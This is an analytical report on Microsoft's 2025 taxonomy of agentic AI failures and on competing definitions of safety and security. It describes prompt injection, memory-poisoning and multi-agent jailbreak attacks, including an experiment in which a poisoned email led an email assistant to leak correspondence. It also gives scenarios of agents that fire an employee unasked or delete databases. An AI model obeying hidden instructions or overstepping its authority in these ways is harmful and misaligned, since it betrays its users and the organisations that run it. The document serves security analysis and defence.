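# Safety and Security Failures in Microsoft's Taxonomy of AI Agent Failures

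## Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of agent failures

Microsoft's taxonomy of AI agent failures lists 27 ways AI agents can go wrong. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own AI products to find weaknesses, published it in April 2025 to help engineers and security staff think through these failures before an agent goes into use. The taxonomy classifies each failure as either safety or security, and as either novel (new with agents) or existing (already known from other AI systems).

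The list comes from Bryan, Severi and colleagues' *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Version 1 came out on 24 April 2025, according to the catalogue entry in TrustThink's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), which links to the PDF on Microsoft's servers. In its launch post, Microsoft refers to its 2019 list of failures in traditional AI systems and to a 2020 list of security failures that it drew up with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and 11 other organisations. The 2020 list has since grown into MITRE ATLAS, a reference catalogue of attacks on AI.

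### AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions. A chatbot answers a question with text. An agent with the job of arranging a business trip looks up flights, pays for one and puts it in the calendar. People in the industry still argue over what exactly counts, as Bryan and colleagues acknowledge, and they took as their starting point the definition of the World Economic Forum (2024): "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals". On those words alone a thermostat would probably be an agent. Bryan and colleagues made the idea more specific with five abilities, and they expect most agents to have some or all of them:

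- Autonomy. The agent makes decisions and acts on them to reach an objective. The trip-booking agent picks a flight without asking about every alternative.
- Environment observation. It takes in information about its surroundings, such as airline prices or the traveller's inbox.
- Environment interaction. It changes those surroundings. Once it has paid for a ticket there is a charge on somebody's card.
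- Memory. It keeps information about the user or the task, for minutes or for months, such as the traveller's dislike of early departures.
- Collaboration. It works with other agents, perhaps handing the hotel booking to one that deals only with hotels.

Bryan and colleagues also expect failures to occur in these abilities. The systems they consider range from a single agent that follows a fixed series of steps when a user asks to several agents that watch for events and respond without a request. Their example is a set of agents that investigate security alerts for a company's analysts, each monitoring a different tool. In a group, one agent may assign tasks to the others, the agents may work as equals towards a consensus, or they may belong to separate systems, as in a swarm of drones.

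### Red teams and indirect prompt injection

A red team plays the attacker so that an organisation can learn where it is weak. The US government's NIST glossary, in its entry *red team*, defines one as a group of people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security holes and ways to make older machine-learning models misclassify their inputs. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024.

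The team goes beyond the government definition by also posing as ordinary users who run into trouble by accident. This helps explain why a group with roots in security included hallucinations and lost knowledge in its taxonomy. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues were already sorting their findings into security and safety, but they used "safety" to mean the generation of illegal and harmful content, such as hate speech or child abuse material. Three months later, the same team used the word much more broadly.

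Language models often struggle to tell the instructions they should follow from the material they should only work on. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in something the system will read, such as a web page or a document. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer who has no access to the assistant sends an email with a hidden instruction, and the assistant shows the user a malicious link. Microsoft (2025) describes possible results of these attacks, from theft of the user's data to actions that the system performs with the user's credentials.

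Bryan and colleagues also call this cross domain prompt injection, or XPIA. They think it may be the most significant failure for agents, because agents get so much of their data from outside sources and because one successful injection can lead to other failures in the taxonomy.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The red team built the list using failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers normally apply to machines and factory processes. The US military developed it in the 1940s, according to *FMEA*, an explainer from ASQ, a professional society for quality management. A team goes through a design piece by piece, asking how each piece could fail and what would happen if it did. The aim is to find the worst possible failures while they are still easy to fix.

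The method depends on distinguishing a failure's cause, mode and effect, which Lindsey (2024) defines in the NASA handbook *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment*. The cause is the basic reason for the failure, such as a design defect. The mode is the manner of failure, or its observable state. The effect is the consequence for the item's operation, function or status.

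A smoke alarm with a dead battery (cause) stays silent when there is smoke (mode), and the household sleeps through a fire (effect). The same alarm can also fail by going off whenever somebody makes toast. This irritates the household, and some households respond by taking the battery out, which causes the alarm to stay silent when there is smoke. So one device can have several failure modes with quite different effects, as IEEE's *Failure Mode* explains using a capacitor, and the effect of one failure can cause another. For this reason, Lindsey asks analysts to record effects at several levels, from the single part up to the whole system.

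Analysts then decide what to fix first. In ASQ's version, they rate each failure's severity, frequency and ease of detection, and usually multiply the three ratings into one number. Bryan and colleagues give no such ratings. They make a few remarks on relative importance, such as the one about XPIA, but these are not enough to rank the 27 entries.

The method was also not designed for AI agents. The military standard behind much later practice, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), expressly excludes software. It covers damage from hostile weapons in a separate procedure, damage mode and effects analysis, with its own worksheet. Bryan and colleagues put ordinary failures and those caused by attackers in a single list, and then needed a way to sort it.

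### How the red team compiled the list

Microsoft has published two accounts of the work, which give its steps in different orders. According to the paper, Bryan and colleagues first systematically interviewed practitioners outside the company who build agents and the software frameworks for them. They then worked with groups across Microsoft, including its research, security and responsible-AI offices and several organisations that build agents. After defining "agent", they studied actual systems. They tested some to induce failures, reviewed code and threat models (engineers' descriptions of how someone might attack a system), and consulted researchers about designs that did not exist yet.

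In the launch post, Microsoft puts its own red-team tests first, the internal consultation second, and the outside interviews last, to "polish the taxonomy further". In the paper, the interviews served to establish what agents are and will become, while the launch post is about the list of failures, so the two accounts may be compatible. But they leave it unclear whether outsiders shaped the list or only commented on it.

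Neither account gives the number of people interviewed or systems tested, so readers cannot tell which entries are based on observed failures and which on reasoning about future products. Many were probably based on such reasoning, since Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which added seven failure modes, describes the first version as "largely forward-looking".

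### The four definitions

Bryan and colleagues call safety and security the two "pillars" of the taxonomy. A security failure results in "loss of confidentiality, availability, or integrity of the agentic AI system". In computer security, confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read what is in a system, integrity means that only they can change it, and availability means that they can use it as they need to. The paper's example is a failure that lets a threat actor "alter the intent of the system". A threat actor is a person or group that deliberately tries to misuse a system or make it fail.

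Safety failures are defined as those that "affect the responsible implementation of AI", "typically resulting in harm to the users ...". The example is a bias built into the system that gives one group of users lower-quality service. Bryan and colleagues leave the scope of "responsible" to Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI, so readers cannot apply the definition with confidence from the paper alone.

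The taxonomy also separates novel failures from existing ones. Novel failures are "unique to agentic AI" and "have not been observed in non-agentic generative AI ...". One example is a breakdown in the messages that agents send each other. Existing failures, such as bias and hallucination, are "observable in other AI systems" and "gain in importance in agentic AI systems due to their increased risk".

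The launch post uses slightly different wording. For security, Microsoft adds the phrase "core security impacts" before naming the same losses. For safety, "typically" becomes "often", and the example becomes a system that gives different users different quality of service "without explicit instructions to do so". This example does not include a bias or a group, so a system that treated people unevenly at random would fit it but not the paper's example.

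For existing failures, "observable" becomes "have been observed", which is stricter because someone must have seen the failure elsewhere. "Increased risk" becomes "impact or likelihood", which only spells out what risk consists of.

### The 27 entries

The names below are those in the paper's overview table, with a short description of each.

| Category | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Novel security | Agent compromise | An attacker gives an existing agent new instructions, or puts a model of the attacker's own behind it |
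| Novel security | Agent injection | An attacker adds a malicious agent to a group of agents |
| Novel security | Agent impersonation | A malicious agent passes for one that the other agents already accept |
| Novel security | Agent flow manipulation | An attacker stops, redirects or reorders the steps of the agents' work |
| Novel security | Agent provisioning poisoning | An attacker tampers with the process that creates new agents |
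| Novel security | Multi-agent jailbreaks | Agents produce, between them, a text that defeats the system's guardrails, so filters for known attacks miss it |
| Novel safety | Intra-agent Responsible AI issues | Harmful language in messages between agents reaches a user |
| Novel safety | Harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios | An agent that serves several people favours some of them |
| Novel safety | Organizational knowledge loss | Staff lose the ability to do work that they have handed to agents |
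| Novel safety | Prioritization leading to user safety issues | An agent puts its objective ahead of the safety of people or other systems |
| Existing security | Memory poisoning and theft | An attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory, and the agent acts on them later |
| Existing security | Targeted knowledge base poisoning | An attacker adds malicious data to the sources an agent consults for its role |
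| Existing security | XPIA | An agent follows instructions hidden in content that it reads |
| Existing security | Human-in-the-loop bypass | An attacker gets round the step at which a person must approve an action, or tricks the person into approving |
| Existing security | Function compromise and malicious functions | An attacker tampers with a tool that the agent uses |
| Existing security | Incorrect permissions | An agent has more access than its user, and an attacker exploits the gap |
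| Existing security | Resource exhaustion | An attacker makes an agent use up computing capacity that others need |
| Existing security | Insufficient isolation | An agent's actions reach systems or people outside its intended scope |
| Existing security | Excessive agency | An agent with loose instructions takes decisions that nobody expected of it |
| Existing security | Loss of data provenance | Agents pass data on without its origin or its labels, and it may reach the wrong person |
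| Existing safety | Insufficient transparency and accountability | The system keeps too few records for anyone to account for a decision |
| Existing safety | Parasocial relationships | A user forms an attachment to an agent and comes to harm through it |
| Existing safety | Bias amplification | An agent absorbs bias from a user or another agent and reinforces it |
| Existing safety | User impersonation | An agent poses as a human being |
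| Existing safety | Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | An agent asks for approval but leaves out what the person would need to know |
| Existing safety | Hallucinations | An agent presents false information as fact |
| Existing safety | Misinterpretation of instructions | An agent mistakes what the user meant and does the wrong thing |

The taxonomy lists 27 failures, 16 in security and 11 in safety. Ten are novel. Six of those are security failures, which Bryan and colleagues expect mainly in systems with more than one agent.

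Two entries have different names in the overview table and the later detailed descriptions. "Function compromise and malicious functions" becomes "Tool compromise", and "Memory poisoning and theft" becomes "Memory poisoning". Bryan and colleagues never describe memory theft.

A single attack can also fall under more than one entry, as the paper's one experiment shows. The researchers built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and gave it a memory that it could write to and search on its own. They sent it an email that instructed it to forward certain messages to an outsider, followed by 30 test emails, ten of which concerned internal code and called for a reply. The assistant forwarded the correspondence in four of these ten cases and replied without checking its memory in the other six. The forwarding rate rose above 80% when the researchers added a line to its standing instructions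 telling it to search its memory before replying.

The test with ten emails on a test system shows that the attack can work, but gives very little evidence of how often it would work against a product. The paper presents the attack as a case of memory poisoning. By the paper's description, it is also XPIA, because the malicious instruction arrived in an email.

### The eight effects

Separately from the 27 entries, Bryan and colleagues list eight effects that a failure can have:

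- Agent misalignment: the agent pursues an aim that its user or creator does not want, whether because of flawed data or because of an attack.
- Agent action abuse: an attacker uses the agent's ability to act for a malicious task, while the agent keeps its original purpose as well.
- Agent denial of service: the agent stops doing its job, or does it so badly that it is useless.
- Incorrect decision-making: a user or the system itself decides wrongly because of flawed information or a flawed process.
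- User trust erosion: a user trusts a system, process, function or organisation less, and this affects later dealings with it.
- Impact outside intended environment: the agent affects something beyond the boundaries that its creator or user intended, for better or worse.
- User harm: the agent's actions or output hurt the user, physically or psychologically for instance.
- Knowledge loss: a user, an organisation or society loses knowledge or abilities.

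Bryan and colleagues list effects only for the ten novel failure modes, though readers who know the engineering method would expect them for every failure mode. For the 17 existing ones, they explain instead why agents raise the risk. All six novel security entries have the same six effects, which are all those on the list except knowledge loss and impact outside the intended environment. None of the ten novel entries has impact outside the intended environment as an effect.

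The taxonomy also separates cause, mode and effect less strictly than Lindsey's handbook does. "Insufficient isolation" and "Incorrect permissions" are design flaws, which an engineer would class as causes. The first effect listed for "Organizational knowledge loss" is "knowledge loss". The main result of a multi-agent jailbreak is agent compromise, which is another entry. Some of this is probably unavoidable in software, where one failure readily sets off another. But the 27 entries are not all the same kind of thing, and anyone counting failures by entry could count one chain of events several times.

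### Stated limits

Bryan and colleagues state two limits. The first is that their taxonomy leaves out failures that agents inherit from their underlying AI models, unless the agent adds something new. A model's tendency to write hateful text on request would presumably be left out. Hallucination is included because an agent can act on its own mistake. In the paper's scenario, an agent running a laboratory experiment invents a melting point that is too high and damages the equipment by heating the material to it. Agents can therefore still have failures that are missing from the list.

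The second limit is that the list is not exhaustive, and not every entry applies to every agent. For example, an attacker can't poison the memory of an assistant that has none, or impersonate the fellow agents of one that works alone. In the launch post, Microsoft called the taxonomy "a first iteration" and invited outsiders to contribute to later ones.

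## Three ways to tell safety from security

Engineers were arguing about the difference between safety and security long before anyone built an AI agent. Some languages, including Spanish, Russian and Swedish, make the distinction harder by using one word for both. *Safety Versus Security*, a conference paper on the nuclear industry by Clements and StJohn-Green, describes a talk on nuclear security for the heads of Spanish-speaking nuclear facilities, who knew a lot about safety but less about security. Someone noticed only at the rehearsal that the Spanish translation no longer distinguished the two.

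English speakers also disagree about what "safety" and "security" mean. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared their meanings in the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

Much of the disagreement arises because people look at different features of a failure. Some ask whether anyone meant harm. Some ask whether the harm goes from the system to the world or the reverse. Others ask which property the system has lost, such as the secrecy of its data.

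### Cause: accident or malice

People who sort by cause put accidents under safety and deliberate harm under security. A bridge collapsing in a storm is a safety failure, and somebody blowing it up is a security failure. Paul (2015), in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, observes that safety engineers traditionally left malevolent behaviour out of their work until attacks such as 9/11 and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

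Engineers can often estimate the odds of an accident, but rarely the odds of an attack. Suppose a plant has three cooling pumps, and each is out of order on one day in a thousand. If the pumps break down independently, all three will be out together on about one day in a billion. But an attacker who reaches the controls can stop all three at once, so the estimate no longer holds. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, a survey of how different branches of engineering treat systems that must not fail, notes that backup parts of this kind only help if their failures are independent, or very nearly so. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the same point about AI in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. A failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it, so people in security prefer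 to plan for the worst case.

Accidents and attacks also call for different tools. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message by a fixed formula. Bob applies the formula to what he receives, and if he gets a different number, he knows that something has changed on the way. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and calculates a new checksum to match. Alice instead needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have. Eve can still alter the message, but she can't produce a matching code without the key.

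Lin and colleagues therefore define both terms by intent. An AI system is safe if it avoids causing "unintended harmful outcomes", and secure if it withstands "intentional attacks". The analogy is convincing as an argument about tools, but it works less well as a way of sorting failures, because Bob is worried about the integrity of the message in both halves of the story, and computer security normally covers integrity. Lin and colleagues include confidentiality, integrity and availability in their definition of security, so a security failure requires both an attack and the loss of one of these properties. An accidental loss of data meets only the second condition.

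Microsoft's own earlier list also went by cause. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which Microsoft wrote with researchers at Harvard and then built into its process for developing secure software, sort 17 failures into two groups:

- 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system. Poisoning is one example. In one experiment, researchers added malicious samples to the data behind a model that chose doses of the blood thinner warfarin. With 8% of the data poisoned, the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients.
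- Six unintended failures, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". In one of these, a robot that earns its reward only for moving a box knocks over a vase that stands in the way.

Some entries differ mainly in their cause. An attacker who adds noise to an X-ray so that a model mistakes a normal scan for an abnormal one causes an intentional failure, while a model that misreads a picture because of fog or ordinary noise fails unintentionally. Siva Kumar and colleagues also record what each failure compromises. They list confidentiality, integrity or availability, sometimes more than one, for every intentional failure, and "Safety of the system" for all six unintended failures. They count the warfarin example as a loss of integrity, although it would harm patients.

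Sorting failures by cause is difficult when a failure has several causes, as most successful attacks do. In their 2004 paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call the cause of a failure a fault. They note that an outside fault usually does damage only if the system already has a vulnerability, typically an unintended programming flaw. An intrusion therefore requires a malicious fault outside the system and, in most cases, an accidental one inside it. An investigator who focuses on the attacker will call the intrusion a security failure, even though the flaw that allowed it was accidental.

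Avižienis and colleagues also separate malice from intention. A developer may knowingly leave out a protection to save money or make a product easier to use, and an operator may deliberately break a rule in an emergency. Neither means harm. Such cases fit awkwardly into a division between "intentional" and "unintentional" failures, and they are common enough in software that a list of failures should have a place for them.

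Sometimes nobody can tell what a user intended. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations and began posting offensive messages after users sent it offensive material. Siva Kumar and colleagues list the case as a poisoning attack. Qi and colleagues use it to illustrate a grey area, in which ordinary users provoke a system out of curiosity or for amusement.

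### Direction: harm to the world or harm to the system

Clements and StJohn-Green quote a definition that they trace to a 2013 book on software engineering. Safety means that "the system must not harm the world", and security means that the world must not harm the system. *Towards Experimental Assessment of Security Threats* makes much the same division, with security protecting the computer system and safety protecting its environment. Neither definition mentions malice, so if they are taken literally, a lightning strike that destroys a server would be a security failure.

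Qi and colleagues avoid this result by putting the attacker back into the definition of security. They typically use safety to mean preventing harm that a system might do to the external environment, and security to mean protecting the system itself from "malicious external actors". A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian and a model producing toxic text are both safety failures. Security includes keeping training data private and stopping outsiders from tampering with it.

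A dispute over jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its own restrictions, illustrates the argument for this approach. Critics say people worry too much about jailbreaks, because a chatbot tricked into explaining how to build a bomb usually gives naive and impractical instructions, and nobody gets hurt. Qi and colleagues reply that the restriction is an important part of the system and an attacker has broken it, which is a security failure even if the public is in little danger. Separating security from safety lets researchers study how to protect the restriction now, before models become capable enough for its failure to matter a great deal. Qi and colleagues made this case in 2024, and it has become stronger as models have improved.

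Distinguishing safety from security by the direction of harm also allows for a security failure that leads to a safety failure. In Qi and colleagues' account, an attacker first compromises some property of the AI system, which may then behave abnormally and harm the people around it. They credit Burns and co-authors (1992) with the idea that safety and security interact. Clements and StJohn-Green give a more direct example, the Trisis malware, which attacked the equipment meant to bring an industrial plant to a safe state when something goes wrong, leaving the plant less able to avoid harming its surroundings.

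Qi and colleagues treat the cause as a separate matter, under the heading of threat models, meaning assumptions about who or what might make a system fail. Security people have mostly assumed an adversary and safety people have mostly assumed accidents, though adversaries now feature more in safety work as well. This separation helps when judging a safeguard. For example, training a chatbot to decline harmful requests reduces accidental harm, but jailbreaks still get around it. Someone who considers only one of these findings will judge the training too kindly or too harshly.

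Anyone who sorts by direction must first decide where the system ends. In Rushby's example, an air traffic control system is responsible for keeping planes a certain distance apart but has no control over whether pilots are alert. A sleepy pilot's mistake therefore comes from outside the control system but from inside the larger air transport system, which includes pilots and the rules about their training. AI agents will often raise the same question, since their tools, their memory and the other agents they work with may belong to different companies. When an agent corrupts a customer's calendar, whether it has harmed the world or damaged itself depends on whether the calendar is part of the system.

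### Property: what the system has lost

Avižienis and colleagues define both terms by the properties of a system that works well. A dependable system has five. Two are availability and integrity, though integrity here rules out accidental damage as well as unauthorised changes. The other three are:

- Reliability: it goes on giving correct service.
- Safety: it has no catastrophic consequences for its users or its environment.
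- Maintainability: people can modify and repair it.

Safety is a single property, while security combines availability, integrity and a sixth property, confidentiality. Availability and integrity also belong to dependability in general.

This approach is attractive because each property gives people something definite to check. For availability, they can measure how long a system was down. For integrity, they can check how much data was corrupted and whether it can be recovered. For confidentiality, they can look at what kind of information leaked. For safety, Avižienis and colleagues suggest asking whether human lives were in danger.

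The approach also shows where properties conflict. Rushby describes a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor if certain readings are out of range. The obvious program starts by treating every reading as normal, then checks them one by one. If it stalls halfway, it may never reach the reading that matters, and the reactor keeps running. A better program treats every reading as abnormal until it has checked it. If this program stalls, the reactor shuts down unnecessarily, so the operator loses availability but nobody is in danger.

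But some failures are neither safety nor security failures, and some are both. A program that occasionally gives an unimportant wrong answer has lost reliability, which doesn't count as either under these definitions. A hospital that loses access to its patients' records has lost availability, which is a security failure. If a patient dies as a result, it is also a safety failure, because the consequences are catastrophic.

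In the 2004 paper, a failure is catastrophic if its harm far exceeds the benefit the system normally provides. Rushby had already objected to an earlier version of this idea because others who use the word "safety" consider only how serious the harm is. His objection seems right, since the benefit-based definition would let a very useful system do considerable damage without counting as unsafe. Rushby prefers the usual meaning of safety in safety engineering, which is the avoidance of unplanned events that cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. He adds that a system can work exactly as specified and still be unsafe if the specification is wrong. The "formally correct" but unsafe outcomes in Microsoft's 2019 list are failures of this sort.

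The word "unauthorized" makes security hard to define. Avižienis and colleagues sum up security as "the absence of unauthorized access to, or handling of, system state". That definition fits a stolen password, but it fits attacks on machine learning less well, because Siva Kumar and colleagues found that seven of their 11 kinds of attack break no traditional rule about access. In model stealing, for example, an attacker asks a model ordinary questions and uses the answers to build a copy. Researchers copied a model that predicted credit risk this way with 1,150 questions, in under ten minutes. The service allowed every question, but the owner still lost something confidential. A definition based on that loss covers the case more easily than one based on permission.

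### One wiped database

Suppose an online pharmacy keeps its customers' details and repeat prescriptions in a database. In one case, an intruder breaks in overnight and deletes everything. In another, a script meant to delete closed accounts has a mistake in it and deletes every account. In both cases, staff arrive in the morning to an empty database, and customers cannot get their medicine.

| Criterion | An intruder wipes the database | A faulty script wipes the database |
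|---|---|---|
| Cause | Security, because somebody did it on purpose | Safety, because it was an accident |
| Direction | Security, because an outsider damaged the system; also safety if customers come to harm | Safety if customers come to harm; otherwise the answer depends on whether the script is part of the system |
| Property | Security, because integrity and availability are lost; also safety if the harm to customers is serious | Security, because availability is lost; also safety if the harm to customers is serious |

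All three criteria classify the intrusion as a security failure. Two of them also allow it to be a safety failure if, for example, someone goes without insulin. The third, cause, makes it only a security failure, because it doesn't depend on what happened to the customers.

The three tests give different answers for the script. By cause, it is a safety failure, even if the pharmacy has a backup and no customer notices. By property, it is a security failure, even though nobody attacked anything. By direction, the answer depends on whether the script is part of the system. If it is, the system has damaged itself, and the short formula about the system and the world doesn't cover that case. If the script came from an outside contractor, the world has harmed the system, so it is a security failure under the short formula. Qi and colleagues would not count it as one, because the contractor meant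 no harm.

The disagreement is easier to understand using what Avižienis and colleagues call the chain of threats, which runs from fault to error to failure. The fault is the cause, and it may lie dormant for a long time, as the mistake in the script did until the script ran. When the fault becomes active, it produces an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's state, in this case the missing records. A failure happens when the error reaches the service that users receive, and the pharmacy can't fill a prescription.

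The intruder and the script start different chains, but the chains are identical from the missing records onwards. People who sort by cause look at the fault, while people who sort by property look at the error or the failure, so they can agree on every fact about the night and still give it different names. The chain also continues past the pharmacy, since a failure in one system is a fault for any system that relies on it. If a clinic orders its medicines there, its staff would describe the empty database as the cause of their own failure.

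At nine in the morning, the staff can see that the data has gone, so they can classify the event by property at once. To classify it by cause, they have to find out who or what deleted the records. That may take days, and a careful intruder could make the deletion look like a mistake. But the cause is what they most need to know to prevent another loss. A backup would help in either case, while better locks would have stopped only the intruder and better testing would have caught only the script.

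### Where Microsoft's 2025 definitions fall

Bryan and colleagues define security by property and safety mainly by harm. Their safety definition is close to the direction criterion, since the people harmed are mostly outside the system. It has no equivalent of "catastrophic", so the harm need not be severe. Neither definition refers to cause. The example of a security failure includes a threat actor, but the security definition does not require one or use the word "unauthorized".

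This differs from Microsoft's 2019 scheme, which sorted failures by whether they were intentional. That scheme already used confidentiality, integrity and availability to label intentional failures. The 2025 taxonomy uses them to define security failures, regardless of intent. The change makes sense for agents, because an agent with access to a company's files can destroy them as thoroughly by misunderstanding an instruction as an attacker could on purpose. It also means that safety and security failures are not mutually exclusive by definition, as intentional and unintentional failures are.

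If the pharmacy replaced its script with an AI agent and the agent made the same mistake, the event would be an unintended failure on the 2019 list, labeled "Safety of the system". Under the 2025 definitions, it would be a security failure if the database counts as part of the agentic system, and also a safety failure if a customer was harmed.

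## The two definitions tested on Microsoft's own examples

Bryan and colleagues wrote at least one sample scenario for every entry in the taxonomy. The scenarios are short and most seem invented, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. But they are a fair test of the definitions, because Microsoft chose them to illustrate its own categories.

### The poisoned email assistant

Almost anybody would call the paper's memory-poisoning experiment a security failure. The poisoned email looked like a routine work question but contained a hidden instruction. The assistant had separate areas of memory for procedures, past events and facts, and it stored the instruction among the facts. It then forwarded correspondence about internal code to an address outside its owner's company. This happened in four of ten cases at first, and in over 80% after the researchers added a line telling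 the assistant to search its memory before answering. Many developers would add such a line anyway so that the assistant uses what it knows about a project.

The attack was also hard to notice. At first the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its replies, but the forwarding became much less obvious after the researchers reworded the instruction. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so an owner who judged it by its everyday work would have found nothing wrong.

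In its launch post, Microsoft says memory poisoning is "particularly insidious" in agents because of the lack of checks on what they store and recall. It suggests requiring outside approval for every change to an agent's memory, limiting which parts of the system can access it, and controlling the format of what is stored. Bryan and colleagues report no test of these defences, so the experiment is evidence of the problem but not of whether the defences work.

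By Microsoft's definition, this is a security failure because the company lost confidentiality and the assistant lost integrity, though availability was unaffected. An outsider received the company's correspondence, and somebody with no authority over the assistant changed its memory.

Suppose instead that nobody attacked the assistant. A manager emails it asking it to copy a contractor on all correspondence about the code, not realising that the contract ended last month. The assistant stores the request and sends the same emails to the contractor, who should no longer see them. The company has lost confidentiality again, so by the definition this is still a security failure. But the taxonomy nearly always classifies its own scenarios without an attacker as safety failures.

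### Two rules and 27 scenarios

Two rules could explain where Microsoft put each entry. Under the loss rule, which Microsoft states, a failure belongs under security if it makes the system lose confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under the attacker rule, which Microsoft never states, a failure belongs under security if a threat actor causes it.

The paper does not define what counts as a loss, but a US government standard, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), defines three kinds, none of which requires an attacker. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information, a loss of integrity is its unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is the disruption of access to information or to a system.

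People disagree most about what integrity means. NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* collects more than 20 definitions, many of them nearly identical. Some cover accidental changes, while others cover only unauthorised ones. This disagreement rarely matters for the taxonomy. When an agent deletes records by mistake, for example, people can no longer use them, so the deletion is a loss of availability under either definition of integrity.

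The table below applies both rules to every scenario. The readings are this report's interpretation, since Bryan and colleagues do not explain each placement. "Doubtful" marks a case that reasonable people could decide either way. If an entry has two scenarios, a loss in either counts.

| Entry | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the scenario | Threat actor |
|---|---|---|
| **Under security** | | |
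| Agent compromise | Integrity, availability: the agent turns away the next user | Yes |
| Agent injection | Integrity, confidentiality: added agents leak data or swing a vote | Yes |
| Agent impersonation | Integrity: work goes to a false agent | Yes |
| Agent flow manipulation | Integrity: the work stops early and the output changes | Yes |
| Agent provisioning poisoning | Integrity: new agents start with a hidden instruction | Yes |
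| Multi-agent jailbreaks | Integrity: the last agent drops its guardrails | Yes |
| Memory poisoning and theft | Integrity, confidentiality: an outsider gets copies of emails | Yes |
| Targeted knowledge base poisoning | Integrity: false feedback improves a performance review | Yes |
| XPIA | Confidentiality: an outsider gets documents | Yes |
| Human-in-the-loop bypass | Doubtful: the user approves an unspecified malicious action | Yes |
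| Function compromise and malicious functions | Integrity, confidentiality: an altered tool sends documents to an outsider | Yes |
| Incorrect permissions | Confidentiality: users see raw HR data | Yes |
| Resource exhaustion | Availability: the agents run out of computing allowance | Yes |
| Insufficient isolation | Confidentiality: an outsider gets data from a database | Yes |
| Excessive agency | Doubtful: the agent dismisses an employee | No |
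| Loss of data provenance | Confidentiality: a user sees classified data | No |
| **Under safety** | | |
| Intra-agent Responsible AI issues | None | No |
| Harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios | None | No |
| Organizational knowledge loss | Doubtful: a company loses access to its agents | No |
| Prioritization leading to user safety issues | Integrity, availability: the agent deletes a database's contents | No |
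| Insufficient transparency and accountability | Doubtful: the company has no records of a decision | No |
| Parasocial relationships | Doubtful: an update wipes the agent's personalisation | No |
| Bias amplification | None | No |
| User impersonation | Doubtful: agents pose as colleagues | No |
| Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | Confidentiality: a sensitive document reaches the wrong people | No |
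| Hallucinations | Doubtful: the agent damages laboratory equipment | No |
| Misinterpretation of instructions | Integrity, availability: the agent deletes a table | No |

The totals are as follows.

| | 16 security entries | 11 safety entries |
|---|---|---|
| Clear loss | 14 | 3 |
| Doubtful | 2 | 5 |
| No loss | 0 | 3 |
| Threat actor | 14 | 0 |
| No threat actor | 2 | 11 |

The attacker rule fits 25 of the 27 entries. The loss rule clearly fits only 17, which are the 14 security entries with a loss and the three safety entries without one. Counting every doubtful case as a fit raises that to 24, so the attacker rule still predicts Microsoft's placements slightly better than Microsoft's own definition does.

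One of the 25 takes a little interpretation. In the knowledge base poisoning scenario, an employee adds flattering feedback to the file used for their own performance review. Bryan and colleagues do not call this employee a threat actor, but the conduct fits the term.

The result also depends on reading the scenarios rather than the general descriptions. The description of insufficient isolation covers any agent that strays outside its intended scope, and an attacker appears only in the scenario. Judged by its description alone, this entry would be an exception, like excessive agency and loss of data provenance. Under safety, the description of user impersonation mentions malicious uses such as phishing. Bryan and colleagues therefore usually but not always followed the attacker rule.

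Three safety scenarios clearly meet the definition of a security failure:

- An agent has the job of adding new entries to a database. When storage runs low, it deletes all the existing entries to make room.
- A user who is discussing one record in a table tells an agent to "get rid of it". The agent deletes the table.
- An agent asks a user for permission to send an email without showing the recipients or the contents. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to people who should not have it.

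The losses in these cases were unauthorised, even though the agents had permission to delete and the user approved the email, because software allowing an action is different from a person authorising it. Nobody decided that the database or the table should be deleted, and Bryan and colleagues write that the recipients of the document "should not have had access".

### The doubtful cases

Neither of the doubtful entries under security describes a definite loss. In the scenario for human-in-the-loop bypass, a tired user approves "the action the threat actor wanted", but Bryan and colleagues never say what the action was. A data leak would clearly make this a security failure, but something like a payment might not.

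In the excessive-agency scenario, a manager asks an agent for advice about an employee who is performing badly. The agent has access to every function of the HR system. It decides that dismissal is the best solution and dismisses the employee without consulting anyone. The decision was wrong, but the personnel record accurately reflects it, even though someone could call the change to the record a loss of integrity.

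The five doubtful entries under safety involve something that resembles a loss, though a sceptic has a good answer to each:

- Organizational knowledge loss. A company hands its financial records to agents, the supplier goes out of business, and nobody remembers how to do the accounts. The company has certainly lost access to the system. But the supplier's collapse caused that, and the entry concerns the lost skills.
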